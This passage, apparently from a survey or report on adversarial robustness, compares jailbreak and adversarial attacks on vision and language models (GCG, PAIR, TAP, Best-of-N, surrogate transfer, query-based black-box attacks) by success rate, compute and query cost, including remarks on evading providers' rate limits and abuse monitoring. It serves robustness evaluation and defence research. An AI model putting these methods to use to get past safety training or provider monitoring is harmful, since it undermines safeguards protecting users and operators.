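Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When the surrogate and target had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, an image optimised on the surrogate raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate. An image optimised on one model became less effective as that model's training continued. With eight very similar surrogates, the attack worked almost as well on most targets as on the surrogates, but it failed on a model trained in two stages instead of one.

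Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the attack changes the input or the model's internal numbers. Suppose two networks compute the same two internal numbers from the input but store them in opposite orders. The first network outputs its first number, and the second outputs its second. Both networks always give the same answer, so any change to the input affects them equally. But adding 1 to the first internal number changes only the first network's output.

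This argument has been extended to networks whose internal representations differ by a random rotation. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, an attack optimised on one network typically has about 1.2% as much effect on the other, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

To test the idea on language models, they optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of tokens. The prompts mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models, but did transfer between 13 fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. The fine-tuned versions' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently trained models.

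Gupta and colleagues argue that image attacks can fail to transfer between vision-language models, even though an image is an input, because many of these models use an adapter to convert images into the language model's internal format. Each model's adapter does this differently, so the image acts more like a change to the internal numbers. When they bypassed the adapter and optimised its output directly, the attack did transfer. GCG texts also transferred between these models, but success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

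### What predicts transfer between language models

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish transferable texts. For each of four models, they calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then generated 10,000 GCG texts per model and measured how far each text shifted the activations along this direction. Texts that pushed the activations further away from refusal worked on more requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered little.

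Most of this evidence concerns new requests to the same model. In a smaller test between models, texts optimised on Llama 3.2 1B transferred better to Qwen2.5 3B than texts optimised on Qwen did to Llama. Llama was smaller but harder to attack, so a surrogate's resistance to attack may matter more than its size.

The team then changed GCG's loss to reward a stronger push away from refusal. On Llama 3.2 1B, the best of six settings raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of text and request. This is a 55% increase, but the success rate was still only 2.1%.

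Similarity between models also predicts transfer. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity by taking 10,000 harmless prompts, finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each in both models' internal representations, and calculating how much the two sets overlapped. In highly similar pairs, a prompt that worked strongly on one model usually worked on the other. Prompts also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so low similarity doesn't protect a model.

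Zou and colleagues had suspected that distillation increases transfer. Angell and colleagues then tested this by training each surrogate on the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with the surrogate's own refusals of harmful ones. For Qwen2.5 14B trained on replies from Gemma 2 27B, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models shared about 59 of every 100 nearest neighbours instead of 44. Transfer improved for all three pairs, both for existing jailbreaks and for new GCG texts. It didn't rise exactly in step with similarity, which they attributed to measuring similarity at only one layer.

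Distillation takes more memory than the attack. Training a 7-billion-parameter surrogate with Adam needs about 84 GB for the weights, gradients and running averages, compared with 14 GB for the weights alone during an attack. At 300 tokens per example, the training takes about as much computation as two standard GCG runs on the same surrogate, and the attacker can reuse the trained surrogate for many requests. The attacker also has to send the target 52,000 queries, but none of them has to be harmful.

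### A small surrogate for Qwen3-8B

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the kind of saving calculated at the start of this section. They optimised GCG texts on Qwen2.5-0.5B and submitted them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. After ten GCG steps, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests from HarmBench and 6% from JailbreakBench. On Qwen2.5-0.5B itself, it succeeded on 99% and 98%.

Their paper identifies the surrogate in the set-up as Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, but in the results, table and figures as Qwen2.5-0.5B. The compute figures fit only the smaller model. The transferred attack achieved several times more success per FLOP than direct attacks on the aligned Tulu models, despite a much lower success rate. An 8-billion-parameter surrogate would have used too much computation to achieve this.

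The paper includes no direct GCG attack on Qwen3-8B, so the closest comparison is Qwen3-4B, where direct attacks succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests. The transferred attack succeeded less than half as often but was about five times as efficient by the paper's measure, success per FLOP. On JailbreakBench, it was three times as efficient.

Success on Qwen3-8B rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that text quality and the target's robustness set this limit, and that more computation would not raise it. But ten steps are only 2% of a standard GCG run. Their framework also stops an attack at its first success. If they applied this rule to the surrogate, most texts stopped improving within ten steps because the surrogate had already complied, which could explain the plateau. Using a surrogate that is harder to attack, or continuing after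 the first success, might give better results.

### When a surrogate can replace the target

A surrogate works best when the attacker lacks the target's weights but has those of a closely related model. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, anyone can use the open model to optimise attacks on the private one. But this surrogate is as large as the target, so it needs just as much memory. A much smaller surrogate needs less memory and computation, but attacks optimised on it are less likely to transfer to the target.

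Transfer also suits attackers who can try many texts and need only some to work. If each text had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of ten would work on about 80% of requests. The real figure would be lower, because some requests are harder than others for every text. Ball and colleagues saw this variation in difficulty within each model they tested.

Extra defences make transfer harder. If a separate filter checks the prompt or the reply, the attack has to get past both the filter and the model, and the attacker may have no surrogate for the filter. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because distillation can undermine safeguards trained into the model.

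For evaluators, a surrogate's gradient is a poor substitute for the target's, because a failed attack may only mean that the surrogate was a bad match. A model's developer has its weights and can attack it directly. If memory is limited, the developer can still compute the target's exact gradient by checkpointing or by loading the weights layer by layer.

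## Attacks that use no gradient

An attacker can use only forward passes, changing the input, checking the output and keeping the changes that help. On the attacker's own hardware, this takes no more memory than ordinary use of the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model and the 32,768-token text, that is about 17 GB, compared with 100 GB for computing a gradient without checkpointing. If the model runs on someone else's server, the attacker needs almost no memory, and the number of queries is the main limit.

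### Measuring one derivative at a time

The most direct substitute for a backward pass is to measure each derivative separately. The attacker raises one number in the input by a small amount h, then lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Changing the number in only one direction would take half as many queries but would be less accurate. If the loss is x³, for example, its slope at x = 1 is 3. With h = 0.1, the one-sided estimate is 3.31 and the two-sided estimate is 3.01.

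A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, and a two-sided estimate of the gradient takes two queries per number, or 301,056 queries, instead of a single backward pass. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's image service, so one estimate would take 2.8 hours there. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for another service, where one estimate would cost about $720. A 50-step PGD attack would take almost six days on the first service and cost about $36,000 on the second.

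The attacker can't make h as small as they like. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) splits the error in the gradient estimate into a part that grows with h, because the loss is curved, and a part that grows as h shrinks, because any error in the measured loss is divided by h. For example, if a service rounds its scores to three decimals, a very small change to one pixel usually won't alter the score.

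*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach practical with two shortcuts. The attack searches for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to the size of the image, so it has only 3,072 numbers to choose. It also estimates derivatives for only 128 of these numbers at a time and updates them immediately. The paper tested the attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier for which one full gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries. The attack used at most 384,000 queries per image, or about 20 minutes on one GPU, and fooled the classifier on 88.9% of images. A white-box attack fooled it on all of them, with changes about a third as large.

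### Random directions

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues changes every number in the image at once. It uses natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method. The attacker draws a random pattern u, adds a small multiple of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple, and measures how the loss differs. This gives the slope along u. The attacker multiplies u by that slope and averages the results over N patterns:

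g = (1/N) Σ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1). Along the pattern (1, 1) the slope is 4, which gives the estimate (4, 4). Along (1, −1) the slope is 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), the true gradient.

Random patterns rarely balance so neatly. For a linear loss with n inputs, an identity that Berahas and colleagues prove implies that a single estimate has an average squared length of n + 2 times that of the gradient. All but one part of this is error, and averaging N estimates divides the error by N:

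average squared error = ((n + 1)/N) · ‖∇L‖²

The typical error is therefore as large as the gradient when N is n + 1. Reducing the error to 10% of the gradient's size takes 100 times as many patterns, or about 15 million for the 224-by-224 image. Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation methods, which need fairly accurate gradients.

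Attacks can succeed with a much less accurate gradient estimate. For a linear loss, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/(N + n + 1)), where N is the number of patterns and n is the number of input values. With 50 patterns, which take 100 queries, the cosine is 0.018 for the 224-by-224 image, seven times the typical value for a single random direction. The attacker can take many steps along such estimates and stop as soon as the label changes.

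Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries, about 1/46 of the number needed for one full finite-difference estimate of the gradient. If the attacker used all 11,550 queries at a single point, the estimate would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the true gradient.

### Random search

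Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't estimate a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, changing every pixel value by the full ε. At each step it picks a square at a random position and randomly chooses, for each colour channel, whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε. It then queries the model once and keeps the change if the loss has improved. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

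With ε at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

These numbers are low even by white-box standards. The 73 queries take about as much computation as 36 PGD steps with frozen weights. But the classifier was undefended, any wrong label counted as success, and the limit of 0.05 is fairly generous.

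The shape of the changes strongly affects the number of queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the square patch with the same number of randomly scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. They attribute this to the small square filters in convolutional layers, because a square patch covers more whole filters than any other shape of the same area. This argument applies only to convolutional networks, and all three ImageNet classifiers were convolutional.

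Classifiers trained to resist attacks take far more queries to fool. On one such classifier for handwritten digits, the team ran the attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per image. This reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% reached by the best white-box attack.

Random search can also succeed where gradients are misleading. One test attacked a digit classifier trained to resist small changes to each pixel, but limited the total size of the change instead. At a limit of 2.0, PGD with 100 random starts left accuracy at 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

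### Attacks that see only the label

Many services return a label without a score. A small change to the image then usually leaves the output the same, because the label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes.

Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how stable the label is. They added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still gave the label they wanted. Each score takes many queries, and the attack needs many scores. The table compares attacks on Inception-v3. ZOO searched for the smallest change that worked, while the others could change each pixel value by at most 0.05.

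| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | 197 (average) | 99.7% |
| NES | All scores | A chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| NES | Top label and its score | A chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES | Top label only | A chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

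At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the three NES attacks would cost about $28, $119 and $6,500 per image.

Later label-only attacks work at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the label. HopSkipJump begins with a heavily altered image that the classifier gets wrong. It runs a binary search between this image and the original to find a point on the boundary. It then tries about 100 small random changes to that point and records which ones leave the image misclassified. It adds up those changes and subtracts the rest to get a direction that leads away from the correct label. The attack takes a step in this direction, searches back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary, and repeats.

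On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median total change to an ImageNet image was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Spread evenly over the image, these are about 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. Boundary Attack, an earlier method that moves randomly along the decision boundary, needed a change of 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Making the classifier give a chosen label was much harder for HopSkipJump too, with a median change of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

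A formula from Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, helps explain why labels are so informative at the boundary. Suppose the attacker tests q perpendicular directions and learns only whether each one helps or hurts. The average squared cosine between the resulting estimate and the true gradient is

(1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / n.

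If the attacker could measure the full slope along each of q random directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be about √(q/n), where n is the number of input values. Knowing only the signs of the slopes lowers the cosine by 20% when q is large. The number of input values matters more. With the signs along 200 directions, the cosine is about 0.03 for a 224-by-224 color image. If the attacker searches only smooth patterns built from 56 by 56 pixels, the cosine is about 0.12, measured against only the part of the gradient that such patterns can represent.

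Xu and colleagues also add momentum, so each step takes earlier steps into account. After 10,000 queries on Swin, a transformer for images, the average change was 3.99 for their method with smooth patterns, 7.02 for QEBA, a method from 2020, and 10.64 for HopSkipJump. On Inception-v4, a convolutional network, QEBA was slightly better than the new method (3.66 compared with 3.92). A version that also uses the gradients of two surrogate models in each estimate reduced the change to about 3 on both networks.

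When the limit applies to each pixel, the attacker can instead search over patterns of plus and minus signs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, analyse attacks that flip the signs of large blocks and then of smaller ones, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. They show that the pattern gradually approaches the sign of the true gradient. Guessing whole patterns at random on a 32-by-32 colour image would take about 47 million guesses to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the gradient's sign pattern.

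### Language models

A forward pass can measure the effect of any token swap directly, so with text there is little reason to estimate a gradient from forward passes. Random token search tests randomly chosen swaps and keeps the best. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, 512 candidates cover less than 0.1% of the 640,000 possible swaps. If GCG is close to random search, as Rando and colleagues argue, dropping the gradient loses little and removes the step that needs the most memory.

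Random token search uses compute to run forward passes. It also needs the probability of the target reply, so the attacker must run the model or use a service that returns token probabilities. Other methods need only the text of the reply.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which a second language model, the attacker, writes prompts for the target model. The target replies, and a judge scores whether the reply complies with the harmful request. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt. Each round takes one call to the target and at least one to the attacker. Both models can run on someone else's server.

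PAIR often succeeds within 20 queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, calls this a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG. But the queries are not equivalent, because most of GCG's are forward passes that measure a loss, while each of PAIR's produces a whole reply and requires work by a second model.

Fixed-template attacks put the request into a ready-made prompt. Each template takes one call to the target model and no attacker model, but someone has to write it, and the attack ends when the templates run out. Best-of-N randomly changes the wording or characters of a prompt and tries each new version until one works. It also needs no attacker model, but it can use many calls to the target.

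### Comparing attacks by target calls

Papers usually test each of these methods with a different number of attempts, which makes their success rates hard to compare. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request. Every reply from the target counted as a call, including refusals and any replies an attack used to prepare. Attacks that needed an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B, and calls to it were counted separately. Testing of a request stopped at the first success.

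The ranking of the attacks depended on how many calls were allowed. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several rewrites in parallel. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A single template from a set called CodeAttack reached 62% with only one call.

The next table gives averages over five target models: two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. A failed attack counts as 100 calls.

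| Attack | Type | Success rate | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting combined with fixed scenarios | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | Random variation | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Rewriting | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | Rewriting | 60.8% | 47.8 |

Most of PAIR's 47.8 calls came from failed attacks, which is why the figure is higher than its reputation for needing fewer than 20 would suggest. Its successful attacks took about 10 calls on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, and about 26 on the smaller gpt-oss model.

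He and colleagues conclude that simple methods remain competitive with complex ones, but their results on newer commercial models are less favourable to simple methods. In a separate test with 20 calls per request and a different judge and set of requests, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 and 43% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the eight CodeAttack templates on 33% and 11%, and Best-of-N on 7% and 12%.

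Methods that use few target calls may need many attacker calls. ReNeLLM checks each rewritten prompt before sending it and rewrites it up to ten times. In the 20-call test, it averaged about 19 attacker calls per request, and TAP averaged about 50. No attack that uses an attacker model was the most efficient in both kinds of call at every success rate.

### Target calls or FLOPs

He et al. object to using FLOPs as the only measure of the resources an attack needs. Outsiders can't calculate a closed model's FLOPs exactly. Providers also limit requests, watch for abuse and suspend accounts, and a FLOP total doesn't show how exposed an attack is to these defences. Optimising a text with GCG on a 0.5-billion-parameter surrogate takes about 26 quadrillion FLOPs, followed by a single call to the target. An attacker could use the same amount of computation to get about 4,600 replies from an 8-billion-parameter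 target, but a provider would be far more likely to notice.

Monitoring is a particular problem for attacks on image classifiers because these attacks send thousands of nearly identical images. *HopSkipJumpAttack* notes that a service could treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Even without monitoring, sending 2.7 million queries at 1,800 per minute would take 25 hours.

Counting FLOPs captures differences in computation between calls that a simple count of calls misses. A call to a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much computation as one to an 8-billion-parameter model, and a long reply takes more than a short one. Counting only target calls also omits work on the attacker's own hardware, whether it is one rewrite or a full GCG run on a surrogate. Gradient attacks and gradient-free attacks can both be measured in FLOPs, which Ehghaghi and colleagues used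 to compare GCG with PAIR and template attacks.

The better unit depends on who runs the model. An attacker who has downloaded the weights faces no rate limit and has no account to lose, so computation is the main constraint, as it is for a developer testing its own model. For an attacker using a commercial service, target calls are usually scarcer. He and colleagues report attacker calls separately, which shows part of what the attack requires beyond target calls. Neither unit includes the work of writing templates. CodeAttack appears to need few target calls and little computation because its designers had already written the templates.

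## Comparing attacks by compute, and whether model size protects

An attack's success rate after a fixed number of steps is a poor measure of the computation it took. On a 7-billion-parameter model, generating a 250-token reply takes about 3.5 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOPs), while one step of GCG with 128 candidates and a 100-token text takes about 183 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that a success rate after ten steps hides differences between models, because a model that complies on the first step and one that complies only on the tenth both count as broken.

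### Work factor

Security engineers describe a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every key, but with a 128-bit key this takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, which is far too many to be practical. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models and measure the effort in FLOPs. They argue that even an imperfect model is good enough if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth to the attacker.

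Cryptographers judge a cipher by the best attack anyone knows. Testing a language model with one particular attack therefore gives only an upper limit on its work factor, because another attack may need less computation. Ciphers also have an advantage over language models, because adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work with almost no extra computation for ordinary users, while doubling a model's size doubles the computation for everyone who uses it.

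### Curves of risk against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks, each limited to ten steps:

| Attack | Computation counted in each step |
|---|---|
| Template attack (JailBroken) | One reply from the target, one verdict from a judge model |
| PAIR | The same, plus a rewrite by a 7-billion-parameter attacker model |
| GCG | 128 candidates, one gradient counted as three forward passes, one reply, one verdict |

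Llama 3.1 8B judges after every step whether the reply is unsafe. If it is, the attack on that request stops. For each step limit, the team plots the attack success rate against the average FLOPs spent per request.

Suppose each step takes 20 TFLOPs, and an attack succeeds on 40% of requests in the first step and another 20% in the second. The curve's first point is 40% risk at 20 TFLOPs. Only the remaining 60% of requests go on to a second step, so the next point is 60% risk at an average of 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 TFLOPs per request. The paper's main measure is the compute at the first point that reaches 50% risk, here 32 TFLOPs. Dividing that average by the 60% success rate gives the average compute per successful attack, about 53 TFLOPs.

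A second measure, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of compute. That makes it an average risk between 0 and 1, but the paper's tables list it in risk per TFLOP, so the reported values seem to have been divided by compute again. The compute needed for 50% risk is easier to interpret.

### Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

To study size, the team attacked three models from the Qwen2.5 family with requests from HarmBench:

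| Parameters | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | GCG: success in 10 steps | Template: TFLOPs to 50% | Template: success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute for GCG rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. The increases on JailbreakBench were almost the same, at 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold, although the two benchmarks share some requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against GCG but poorly against templates.

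Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a bigger model. A forward pass through 7 billion parameters takes 14 times as many FLOPs as one through 0.5 billion, so GCG's compute would rise about 14-fold even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps on both models. Dividing 20 by 14 suggests that GCG needed only 1.4 times as many steps on the larger model.

That figure is somewhat too low, because the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target's size. On the smallest model, the judge accounts for nearly all the compute of the template attack and a large part of GCG's. The paper says the judge's input is about 2,000 tokens long, which would take 32 TFLOPs per verdict. But the whole template attack reached 50% with 8.2 TFLOPs, so the input must have been about 500 tokens or less. After allowing for the judge's compute at that length, GCG probably needed two to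 three times as many steps on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the smallest one, and the template attack about twice as many.

The large gap between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases therefore comes mostly from counting the judge's compute. An attacker doesn't need to run an 8-billion-parameter judge after every step, and without it the two attacks' compute would have grown by similar factors. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence. GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73%, while the rate for templates fell only from 99% to 94%.

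GCG's compute rose 2.3-fold between 3 and 7 billion parameters, in proportion to model size. By this measure, all the added resistance came between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

### Training at a fixed size

Comparing models of the same size avoids this problem. Tulu 3 is an open family based on Llama 3.1 8B, and its developers released a version from each stage of training. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on preferences between answers (DPO), and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). The table gives the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench:

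| Version | GCG | PAIR | Template | Template: success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on examples | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| After DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| After RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

DPO and RLVR made the model easier to break than it had been after the first round of fine-tuning. Even so, breaking the final version with GCG took 8.5 times as much compute as breaking the pretrained version, which is the same size. Training evidently affected resistance much more than going from 3 to 7 billion parameters did in Qwen2.5.

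Safety training can also make a model less vulnerable to one attack and more vulnerable to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained with reinforcement learning to be safer. PAIR's success within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% and the template attack's from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. GCG reached 50% success on the safety-trained model after 189 TFLOPs, but never reached it on the original. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, where GCG's success rose from 28% to 63%.

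Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language attacks, so the model did not learn to resist GCG's odd token sequences. That would explain why the model did not improve, but not why it got worse. With only one pair of models, it is hard to tell whether the safety training or some other difference was responsible.

Protection also varied by topic. On SafeRL, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% on requests about harassment as on requests about cybercrime.

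### Ten steps and one judge

Ten steps with 128 candidates use about half a percent of the computation of a standard GCG run and leave at least half of a 20-token text unchanged. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were not enough. The test measures how quickly an attack progresses against a model at the start, and a full run may rank the models differently.

The results also depend heavily on the judge, which is given the attacker's latest prompt and the reply but not the original request. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR rewrites a request about piracy until the target gives a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge counts this as a success. Because the attack stops at the first unsafe verdict, the chance of such a mistake grows over ten steps.

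Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 200 iterations on the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-4o judged 62.6% of the replies harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues reported 99% after ten steps. The requests differed, but twenty times as many steps are unlikely to make the attack weaker, so a lenient judge in the ten-step study probably explains much of the gap.

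The absolute FLOP figures are uncertain too. By the paper's formula and stated text lengths, one GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 168 TFLOPs, yet the pretrained Tulu model reached 50% risk after 59.3 TFLOPs. The totals could be off by a factor of three or more. Comparisons between models of the same size should be more reliable, since the same error probably affects both models.

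### Larger models in other studies

Tan and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. With GPT-4o as judge, the attack's success rate on harmful requests was 62.6% for the smallest model, 39.9% for Llama and 4.0% for GPT-OSS. They attribute the decline to size and suggest that larger models have more complex loss surfaces that are harder to search.

But the three models come from three different developers, so they differ in training as well as size. GPT-OSS also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which could interfere with an attack that tries to control how the reply begins. It has about 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.6 billion of them for each token, so a forward pass takes less compute than one through an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Even on GPT-OSS, success rose to 12.3% on harmful coding requests. The attack tested 20,000 candidates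 per request, less than a tenth as many as a standard run. *Claudini* later reached 80% on a safety classifier built from the same model, using more compute and better algorithms.

*HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between model size and robustness within model families, but large differences between families. It concluded that training procedures and data matter far more than size.

A newer comparison by He and colleagues includes two families, each with a small and a large model. The table shows success within 100 calls to the target:

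| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% |

All 11 attacks did worse on the larger GPT-OSS model than on the smaller one, but seven of them did better on the larger Llama model. TAP needed fewer calls on average on the larger Llama model, 10.9 compared with 16.2, though each call took more computation.

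Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) conducted the most systematic study of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mostly attacked classifiers, for which success is easy to define. An attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel a text that it had labeled correctly. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

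Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. When Pythia models classified film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they detected spam, the attack succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. When they compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

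To separate a model's resistance to attack from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, Howe and colleagues divided the attack's compute by the compute used to pretrain the target. Both amounts are proportional to the number of parameters, so model size cancels out. Pythia's developers trained every size on about 300 billion tokens. One GCG step with 128 candidates on a 100-token text therefore uses about 14 billionths of the pretraining compute, whether the model has 10 million parameters or 10 billion.

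Even on this scale, larger models were usually harder to attack, though not in every combination of model family, task and attack. Larger Pythia models consistently needed more GCG iterations. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations, which fits the small differences that Ehghaghi and colleagues found between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and found that robustness rose steadily with model size. The chat models had undergone safety training, and the team thinks larger models learn more from each training example.

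### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on attacked texts in rounds, generating new attacks against the current model each time. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more total FLOPs, because each round took more computation.

Training against GCG with the altered text at the end of the prompt did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put that text at the start. Larger models did cope better than smaller ones when the text came 90% of the way through the prompt.

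The team then measured how much more compute an attacker needs when the defender uses more. On a log-log plot of attacker compute against defender compute, a slope of 1 means the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does. All the measured slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute forces the attacker to use only twice as much.

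Larger models started from a better position, however, and the curves shifted in the defender's favour as size increased. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. This forecast is based on spam classifiers and a threshold of 2% attack success. It also doesn't account for the fact that a developer trains the model once for all its users, while an attacker who optimises each text separately has to use more compute for every one.

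One experiment used only 0.001% of pretraining compute for adversarial training. For the largest Pythia model, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a standard GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model. After this training, an attack on the spam task using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded less than 10% of the time, down from 50%. Developers could do far more adversarial training than this, but nobody knows whether the slopes would stay the same.

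### Does success level off?

Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly as they spent more compute on an attack, with and without adversarial training. They describe the relationship as

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b,

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. While the success rate is low, it grows roughly as κᵃ. If a is 0.5, four times as much compute doubles it. The curve flattens as it nears 100% but has no lower ceiling.

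Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, instead fitted a curve that can level off below 100%. Such a curve has the general form

s = s_max · (1 − e^(−C/C₀)),

where C is the attacker's compute, s_max is the ceiling and C₀ sets how fast the attack approaches it. After 3C₀, the attack has reached 95% of its ceiling. They compared four kinds of attack on one FLOP scale, and attacks that rewrite prompts were generally more efficient than attacks that optimise tokens.

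Recent commercial models show a similar early rise. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came in the first step. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 came in the first step, and by the third step each further round added far fewer. PAP doesn't refine its prompts, so it used the least compute of any attack in the study, yet it was the most effective against Fable 5.1, the newest model tested.

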